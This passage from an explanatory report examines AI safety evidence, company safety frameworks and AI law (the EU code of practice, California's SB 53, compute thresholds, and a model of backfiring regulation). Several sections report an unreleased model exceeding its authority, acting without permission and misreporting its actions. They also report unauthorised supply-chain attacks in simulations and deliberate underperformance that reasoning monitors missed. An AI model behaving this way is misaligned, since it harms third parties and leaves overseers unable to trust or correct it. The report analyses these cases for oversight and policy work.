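Outside tests of the safeguards gave mixed results. Four private organisations searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol.

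The evidence on whether Astra stays within its instructions is harder to reconcile. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left surrounding infrastructure that they could attack instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on.

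Both findings can be true, because OpenAI modelled its test on one known incident, the Hugging Face breach, and a model that passes may still fail in a different situation. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to warn that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Judgements close to the line

Safety training can make it harder to measure whether a model has reached a risk threshold, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra refused many questions and answered 63 per cent correctly, below the indicative threshold of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated Astra as High for biological and chemical risks.

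Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. In June 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had also reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

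The threshold had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* tracks the wording of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An earlier version described CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems closer to the old wording.

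Outside confirmation is weaker here than for Astra's cyber abilities. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the published evidence for a later model, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2, and noted that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human participants. Reviewers can check whether the conclusion follows from the published results, but they can't confirm those results without running their own tests.

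### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes the news to The New York Times. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

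In OpenAI's own tests, the model reportedly sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It had also become less likely to slack off on hard tasks. According to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The British institute's finding on supply-chain attacks makes the problem more believable but doesn't confirm it, because the finding concerns the earlier Astra.

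GPT-6 Astra went on sale despite having dangerous skills, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved badly, did not. One likely reason is that a company can limit the use of a dangerous skill by screening requests for it, but has a much harder time controlling a tendency to exceed instructions in a product meant to work for long stretches without supervision.

Customers would also have noticed and resented this fault, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. The decision is good evidence that a test result can stop a release, but much weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that pleases its customers and endangers other people.

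### What companies let others study

Companies also shape research, because they hold most of the evidence. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that outsiders have little access to records of how people use the models or to the data used to adjust a model's behaviour. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, sometimes found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI could build its bait test soon after the Hugging Face breach because the agents involved were its own.

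Hiring and budgets matter too. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with both company and university authors, although researchers constantly move between the two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had reportedly broken a promise to give the team 20 per cent of the company's computing power.

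To see which research becomes public, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks and uses. When a paper came from several institutions, they gave each one a share of the credit.

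Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16 per cent compared with 12. Their generative AI papers were also cited more, averaging 78 citations each against 22 for those from universities. But corporate safety research concentrated increasingly on the period before release, especially on testing and alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend), and universities did most of the work on bias.

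Only 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of academic ones dealt with high-risk settings such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation, persuasion and false answers. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones covered effects such as flattery and persuasion. None examined addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although both were already the subject of lawsuits.

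These counts probably miss some relevant work. The medical search, for example, looked for terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. The team also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their safety tests. Astra's card draws on difficult conversations from real use and describes how OpenAI monitors the model after release. If the counts had included such documents and run beyond March 2025, the corporate record on deployed systems might look better. But companies choose what to measure for their system cards, and they usually don't include the data others would need to repeat the analysis.

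Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Companies also have good reason to keep detailed logs private, because the logs can reveal bias or manipulation and become evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples, auditors fuller records, and regulators the power to demand the rest. They would also legally protect companies that share data and researchers who study it. That protection would reduce the legal risk of sharing, but a company might still refuse because the data would help its competitors.

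### Could safety research raise the risk?

More research might not help if the wrong companies ignore it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that it could even do harm where no law requires companies to apply the results. The argument has four premises:

- Companies with more capable models improve them faster.
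- Careful companies develop more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, careful companies adopt new safety measures and reckless ones mostly do not.

If all four conditions hold, each new safeguard slows the careful companies, and investment and self-improving AI then widen the gap between them and their less careful competitors. The essay therefore recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, even if the money has to come from research.

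Safety research can raise the overall risk of catastrophe if it slows a careful company enough for a reckless rival to overtake it. Whether it does depends on how much the research reduces each company's risk and how much it changes their chances of leading. Suppose the careful company has a 60 per cent chance of leading the field and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads. Otherwise its rival leads, with a 30 per cent chance of causing one. The overall risk is 18 per cent. Researchers then invent a safeguard that halves the careful company's risk to 5 per cent but slows it down. The overall risk rises only if the careful company's chance of leading falls below 48 per cent. If the rival also adopts enough of the safeguard to cut its own risk to 25 per cent, that threshold drops to 35 per cent.

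Some evidence suggests that safeguards slow a company down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. With a fixed computing budget, that leaves about 17 per cent less for everything else. The company also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules.

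But carelessness also causes delays. OpenAI imposed many of those rules, and paused some training, because of the Hugging Face breach. The essay concedes that accidents may set reckless companies back, but answers that an advanced AI system might hide its faults until it is too late. That answer is persuasive for the worst dangers, but ordinary failures still slow companies down before then.

OpenAI's record also makes it hard to sort companies into careful and reckless ones. After that breach, it chose the stricter label for Astra and shelved Astra's successor. A careful company that slows down may also lose less ground than the essay assumes, because in Gan's model, described earlier, its rivals respond by cutting their own research somewhat. Some customers might prefer the safer supplier too, though the essay argues that the failures businesses worry about, such as data leaks, may have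 little to do with catastrophe.

Safety research could also raise risk by making release easier. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards before the company can release it, so better safeguards helped put Astra on the market. A simple model by Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, helps explain this effect. The safety range is the highest level of capability a developer can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the level it has reached. Development is safe while the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, but a company that always builds up to the new limit gains capability without any extra margin for error.

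The safeguards can still be useful, since the company might otherwise have released weaker ones or none. Their net effect depends on whether the company would have waited without them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that tests of dangerous abilities lose much of their value if a company cannot hold back after a bad result. Their argument supports restraint alongside research, a milder conclusion than the essay's claim that research without enough policy work increases the danger.

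### Can safety work keep up?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing reduces how much researchers can learn at each level of capability. Suppose models of a certain strength would normally be the best available for a year. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only six months with those models before stronger ones replace them. Unless researchers work twice as fast, they will have made less progress on safety by the time each new level arrives.

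Supporters of rapid development argue that alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing development would also slow safety work. They may be right that researchers get more done in a month with a stronger model. But a race leaves less time at every level of capability, including the levels where research is most productive. It would have to attract enough additional safety work to make up for the lost time, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because competition draws people and AI systems into capability research. If stronger models do make safety research more productive, a delay is more valuable later, when those models are available.

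The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra gives a rough measure of how well safety work is keeping up. Several of the results concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting, which companies monitor for signs of misconduct.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak attempts in cybersecurity | 59% | 91.5% |
| Monitor of written reasoning caught deliberate underperformance when the model had orders to hide it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
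| Followed a restriction on its written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Refusals improved, but reading the model's written reasoning, an important method of oversight, became less reliable. Astra can do much more without writing its reasoning down, although the institute warned that prior exposure to the problems might have inflated the maths result. Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

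A low score on a threshold test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 85 to 69 per cent when instructed to, and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of this underperformance. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that deliberately underperformed in secret. The experiments don't show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to.

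Companies hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real faults from its internal research, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Six of the tasks concerned alignment and required Astra to rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for. Astra solved 78 per cent of the 41 tasks, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for a High rating in AI self-improvement.

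That is substantial help, but six tasks are too few to show that a model can do alignment research, and finding faults in experiments also speeds up capability work. Which kind of research gains more depends on where a company directs its models and computing power. When OpenAI moved its paused projects into more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

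## How do research findings become law?

OpenAI wrote the threshold that Astra crossed and could have changed it. A threshold in a statute is harder to change, but few legislators know enough about AI to choose one, so legislators turn to researchers. The European Union and California both sought researchers' help in 2024 and 2025. The EU had already passed its law and needed experts to work out the details. California's governor had just vetoed a bill and wanted experts to advise on a replacement.

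### Nine experts write a European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves much of how to do so unspecified. The European Commission therefore appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of a safety chapter for a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it as an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Other developers have to find their own way to show this.

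Some of the nine drafters had helped produce the research they drew on. Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by 96 experts, and Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake contributed to it. A fourth drafter, Markus Anderljung, had co-written early work on regulating models by the computing power used to train them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites that work.

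The chapter's main tool is the safety framework, which several companies were already using. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory to define tiers of risk and say which safeguards each tier requires. Signatories run light tests at set points during a model's life and a full assessment before release. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which gives regulators a forecast they could not easily make themselves.

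Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in October 2024. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the first draft included open questions for readers, and the experts received 354 written submissions on it and heard from developers in separate workshops. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mainly clarified the text and added detail. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that about 1,000 stakeholders were involved by March 2025 and that the third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final version of July 2025 had ten. The law firm Freshfields, in *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, describes this change as streamlining and consolidation, so the duties are not necessarily weaker.

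One substantive change concerned large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft required every signatory to assess this risk, but the third required them only to consider it. The final code kept four categories of risk that signatories had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The experts could not settle everything in the code. In an accompanying statement, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to hire many more technical staff. They considered existing protection for whistleblowers too limited and wanted a dedicated channel for reports about AI. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers but warned that the Act's threshold might soon cover hundreds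 of models. More than a year later, in September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) described the same threshold as still in force.

### From a veto to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to prepare safety protocols before training a large model and to hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a model was used in risky settings. He called for rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead an expert report.

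Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed no particular bill. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know and outsiders check it. Part of their case was historical: tobacco companies had hidden evidence of harm, and oil companies had known of climate risks that the public did not. Part of it was measurement. An index that scored 14 developers on openness in 2024 gave them an average of 31 per cent for how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for the effects of their models in use. (Bommasani, the report's joint lead writer, also led the index.)

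The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 sets of comments. The final version, published in June, added new evidence about biological weapons and sharpened its criticism of thresholds that rely on computing power alone.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced that the bill enacted the group's recommendations. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill incorporates some of them and lists what the legislature removed to satisfy opponents.

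| What the experts favoured | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Public information on safety practices and tests | Kept, in summary form and with redactions, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Assessment by independent evaluators | Developers disclose how far they use them; compulsory audits from 2030 removed |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Left out |
| Protection for whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Kept for employees who work on these risks; contractors removed |
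| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Kept, with a narrower definition of an incident |
| Disclosure about training data and use across the economy | Left out, though an earlier state law covers training data |
| Thresholds that officials can update easily | A state department advises each year from 2027; only the legislature can change them |

The final law relies more on trust and less on verification than the original proposal did. A developer must publish its framework and follow it, but nobody outside the company has to check that it does. The law also no longer protects contractors, including hired testers, who are among the people most likely to notice a problem.

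The narrower definition of an incident is easier to defend, because Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a small, precise set of harms so that important reports would not get lost. But SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if someone is injured or killed. A theft that had not yet hurt anyone would be an early warning that a reporting system should collect.

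Both sides used the report. Anthropic supported the bill as an application of "trust but verify". Business groups seeking amendments quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, since small companies can also build risky models. The report offered principles with qualifications rather than a draft bill, so legislators could cite it for what they kept and drop the rest without openly contradicting it. Independent checking came up again in 2026, in SB 813 and in the proposals of Newsom's new expert group.

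### Turning computing power into a legal trigger

Both laws depend on a number from AI research: the total of basic arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 12 days to reach the first and 116 days to reach the second. (The Assembly committee's analysis at one point mistakes this total for a speed.)

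Training-compute thresholds have different legal effects in the EU and California. In the EU, a model poses systemic risk if, among other conditions, its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other facts, such as its test results or number of business users. California has no equivalent discretion. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a "frontier developer" with basic duties, and revenue above $500 million adds heavier ones.

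Legislators would prefer to regulate danger directly, but they would have to measure it first. A developer can test how a model performs on dangerous tasks only once there is something to test, and it learns what people do with the model only after release. A duty that applies during training therefore needs a trigger that is known beforehand, such as the amount of computing the training will use, which the developer can estimate before it starts. Companies that run data centres may also be able to check the figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that few companies can afford training runs large enough to trigger the rules, so nearly everyone else is exempt.

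The weakness is that the link between computing and capability keeps changing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest.

Meanwhile, the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Suppose the best model in some year takes exactly 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the threshold. Three years later, the best model would take 64 times as many, so a new model at the threshold would be far behind the frontier. But even at the slow rate of efficiency gains, a developer could by then match the original model with one twenty-seventh of the computing, well below the threshold.

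A fixed threshold can thus come to cover too many models for one purpose and too few for another. Legislators should raise it over time if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, and the drafters of the EU code suggested updating it for this reason. They should lower it, as *The Closing Window* argues, if the law is meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger.

Developers can also make models more capable in ways the training total does not capture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can also improve its results without adding to the training total. *Beyond Training* therefore treats the threshold as a first filter and leaves what happens after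 training to other rules. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view.

A specialised model may need far less computing to be dangerous. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. That power helps, but the Commission has to notice the model and make a decision, so designation lacks the threshold's main advantage, which is that developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross it.

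### Act now or wait?

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 calls the choice facing legislators the "evidence dilemma". If they act early on weak evidence, the rule may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur before they act, especially if capabilities jump suddenly.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a threat is real, and that it would cost society 100 if it is. A rule that costs 10 would prevent it entirely. Waiting a year would reveal the truth, but some share of the harm, f, would occur during that year if the threat is real. Acting now costs 10. Waiting has an expected cost of

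0.2 × 100f + 0.2 × 10 = 20f + 2,

where the first part is the harm suffered during the year and the second is the cost of the rule, which legislators adopt only if the threat turns out to be real. The two options cost the same when f is 0.4. If a tenth of the harm falls in the first year, waiting costs 4 and is clearly better. If 70 per cent does, waiting costs 16.

The example assumes that legislators will have an answer after waiting a year. If they learn nothing, they face the same choice, and some of the harm has already happened. Suppose a tenth of the harm falls in the first year, and let q be the chance that they learn the answer that year. If they don't, adopting the rule is still their best choice, so the expected cost of waiting is 12 − 8q. Waiting is better than acting now only if q is above 25 per cent.

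That gives legislators a third option, which is to adopt a small measure that produces evidence. If q is only 20 per cent, waiting costs 10.4 and acting now costs slightly less. If a reporting duty that costs 1 raises q to 80 per cent, waiting costs 6.6, including the duty. Such a measure can therefore be better than either a full rule or simply waiting. The calculation leaves out a good deal, such as rules that work only in part or are hard to repeal once companies have adapted to them. It also assumes that society can absorb a loss of 100. Many people would accept a higher cost to avoid risking an irreversible catastrophe.

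Researchers disagree less about the role of evidence in AI policy than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Science, 2025), Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including all three leaders of the California report, argue that policy should follow evidence and also help create it, for example through testing before release, disclosure, and protection for outside researchers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also want governments to start by seeking evidence. But they worry that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and they note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

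The difference matters most when the evidence stays weak. AI companies often hold the data, so proof of a risk may be missing because outsiders couldn't look for it. Legislators who insist on proof then reward companies for disclosing less. That makes Casper and colleagues' warning persuasive, though it leaves open how burdensome a rule legislators should accept on the basis of a suspicion. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, again led by Bengio, describes the dilemma without recommending a policy.

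The European code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and tells signatories to consider current trends when they identify risks, while SB 53 is mostly meant to gather information. In the few months between the draft and final reports by California's experts, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Waiting did produce evidence, but it came largely from the companies under discussion, which had chosen to publish it.

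### Evidence from inside the state

Government AI institutes reduce this dependence because their staff can test models and explain the results to ministers directly. The drafters of the EU code praised the UK AI Security Institute for hiring quickly, paying technical staff unusually well and having a team of headhunters, who travelled to California to approach candidates. These practices had attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, had good staff but too few. The drafters wanted 100 people in its safety unit and observed that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

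The UK institute's cyber evaluations in 2026 found unauthorised supply-chain attacks by Astra, giving the government information that OpenAI's own tests had missed. The system card alone would have given a minister a more reassuring picture.

Whether the finding changed government policy is less clear. The institute cannot issue an order based on a bad result, and the text that companies signed at President Macron's meeting added no sanctions. The AI Office, by contrast, has a law to apply but too little expertise of its own.

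Tests by AI safety institutes might eventually give legislators a better basis than computing power for deciding which models a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on dangerous capabilities promising, because they are closer to what a law is meant to prevent, but ask which tests are trustworthy enough to carry legal weight. They suggest that testing by the British and American institutes may provide some guidance. An international network of institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024, has run joint tests to compare methods. If two institutes can test the same model and get the same result, legislators have more reason to write that test into law.

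### Evidence that governments pay for or demand

Much of the new evidence will come from reporting requirements. The EU code requires signatories to notify the AI Office of their safety frameworks, including their forecasts, and to keep records that would help explain a serious incident. In California, developers must report incidents and summarise the risks of models they use internally. Both sets of requirements give officials information that outside researchers have never had.

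Most of what AI companies report under California's SB 53 stays with state officials, because the law exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals of incidents each year. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, and some details would help attackers. But a researcher who sees only yearly totals can't work out why a safeguard failed, so another company may repeat the mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that agencies be able to share anonymised findings with other developers, which might prevent some repeated mistakes while revealing little confidential information.

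Governments can also pay for research directly. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to let universities study models at a scale that only companies can now afford. The consortium's plan is due by January 2027, and even the planning depends on funding from the legislature.

### When researchers disagree

A legislator who asks researchers which AI risks need a law may get different answers from two fields. Researchers in the academic field of AI safety mostly study harms that more capable models might cause, while those in AI ethics mostly study injustice and other harms that AI already causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that this divide influences which risks governments prioritize.

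One study collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. About 95 per cent did not engage substantially with the other field. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field.

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the split. A paper about a narrow technical problem has no particular reason to discuss the other field, and its authors may not disagree with that field. The study also measures papers rather than advice to governments. Its finding that both fields worry about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance is more useful to a legislator. That overlap may help to explain why disclosure is the part of California's expert report that survived best.

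Where the fields diverge, legislators have to choose between their priorities, sometimes without saying so. In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data, which are typical concerns of AI ethics. SB 53 nonetheless defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that wrongly denied thousands of people a job or a loan would fall outside that definition, however strong the evidence against it. Discrimination was similarly removed from the EU code's compulsory list, though other parts of EU law cover it.

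Safety researchers also disagree among themselves about timing. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts expect societal-scale harm from hacking, biological attacks or loss of control within months, while others think it is decades away. In the earlier example, they would disagree about f, the share of the harm that arrives while legislators wait. Two advisers who agree on how likely and how severe a threat is can therefore still give opposite advice about whether to act now.

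## When do safety rules make AI safer, and when do they backfire?

Legislators must choose which companies to regulate. Many AI products pass through both a developer and a downstream firm, and a rule for either changes the other's incentives. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled this interaction in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026). They found that a modest rule for downstream firms alone can make a product less safe than no rule would.

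### A floor for one company

In the simplest version of the model, safety is the only quality customers pay for. The developer goes first and brings the product to a safety level β₀. The downstream firm then raises it to β₁, and customers pay r for each unit of that final level. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the downstream firm receives the rest. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds, multiplied by a cost coefficient (c₀ for the developer, c₁ for the downstream firm), so each further improvement costs more than the last. The payoffs are

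developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)².

The solution starts with the downstream firm, which moves last. It adds safety until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when the firm has added (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). This amount doesn't depend on how much safety the developer added, so each unit the developer adds raises final safety by a full unit. The developer's best investment is therefore δr/(2c₀).

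Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, both cost coefficients are 1, and the companies split revenue evenly. Each company then adds 0.5 units of safety, so final safety is 1.0. Each earns 1 in revenue and pays 0.25 in costs, for a profit of 0.75.

Now a regulator forbids the downstream firm to sell anything with a safety level below 0.95, when the product is already at 1.0. If the developer invests nothing, the downstream firm must supply the whole 0.95 itself or leave the market. Supplying it costs about 0.90 and brings in 0.95, so the downstream firm stays and makes a profit of about 0.05. The developer can foresee this, so it invests nothing and still collects 0.95. The rule therefore lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.95, even though both firms obey it.

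The table works out other combinations with the same numbers.

| Floor on developer | Floor on downstream firm | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
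| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the developer faces no floor, any downstream floor between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires in this example. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above 1.0, the product becomes safer because it has to meet the floor, but the developer invests only enough to stop the downstream firm from quitting and keeps all the profit. A floor on the developer prevents backfiring only if it is high enough. With a downstream floor of 0.95, a developer floor of 0.3 still leaves safety at 0.95. The regulator would have to raise the developer floor to about 0.45 before the developer went back to investing 0.5.

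Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 raise safety and leave both companies richer, but the companies need a regulator to get there because the downstream firm moves last. Once the developer has invested 0.6, the downstream firm earns 0.84 by adding the 0.6 it promised and 0.85 by adding its usual 0.5. If it adds only 0.5, the developer earns 0.74, less than the 0.75 it earns with no deal, so the developer never makes the extra investment. The floors make both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

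### When the effect appears

The example holds the split of revenue fixed, but in the paper the companies also bargain over it, after they learn the rule and before they invest. In one of the paper's examples, revenue is 1 per unit of safety and the downstream floor is 0.49, just below the unregulated level of 0.5. The companies choose the split with the largest combined profit, which under the rule gives the developer about 88 per cent of the revenue. The developer invests 0.245, almost as much as the 0.25 it would invest without the rule. Its profit roughly doubles, from 0.19 to 0.37, while the downstream firm makes no profit.

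Bargaining therefore preserves most of the developer's effort here, and the rule mainly moves money between the two firms. A downstream firm with any leverage would resist a deal that left it with nothing. Laufer and colleagues also tried two fairer ways of bargaining, one that maximises the product of the two firms' profits and one that maximises the smaller profit. Across a grid of 49,686 simulated games, safety rules backfired in some cases under each of the three ways of bargaining.

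For the safety-only version, they show that whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some downstream floor just below the unregulated level will backfire. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer takes a larger share. If the developer in the first example received just a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

A fuller version of the model adds performance as a second quality that customers pay for. Backfiring then occurs whenever both companies would have invested in both qualities without a rule, which requires that neither safety work nor performance work makes the other too expensive. In the model, a rule for the developer alone never backfires, because the downstream company doesn't respond by adding less safety.

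### How far to trust it

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law. It isolates one mechanism, and several of its assumptions affect how strong that mechanism would be in practice.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that safety is a single quantity, so the downstream firm can supply whatever the developer leaves out. Laufer's own example, a company that adapts a model to summarise doctors' notes, shows why this may be wrong. The company can check whether the summaries are clinically accurate, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If reaching the floor requires work that only the developer can do, the developer can't leave everything to its customer, and the effect shrinks or disappears. The assumption fits some kinds of safety better than others,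 since a downstream firm can probably compensate for poor accuracy in its own field, but not for a model that hides its reasoning.

The model also has only one developer and one downstream firm. A real developer sells the same AI model to thousands of customers, and those with no safety floor may leave if quality falls. Laufer and colleagues list competition and costs that grow in other ways among their open questions. They also acknowledge that adapting an AI model can make it less safe, but in their equations the downstream firm can only add safety.

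The regulator in the model imposes penalties so severe that nobody breaks the rule, but weaker enforcement would not remove the problem. Suppose the downstream firm in the first example faced an expected fine of 0.1 for ignoring the 0.95 floor. The developer would then have to invest about 0.13 to make compliance worthwhile for that firm, and final safety would still be 0.95.

Finally, the companies profit from well-placed safety floors because customers pay for every unit of safety. When the harm falls on outsiders, customers may pay little to prevent it. Floors would then cost both companies money, but society might still want them.

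### Whom the laws bind

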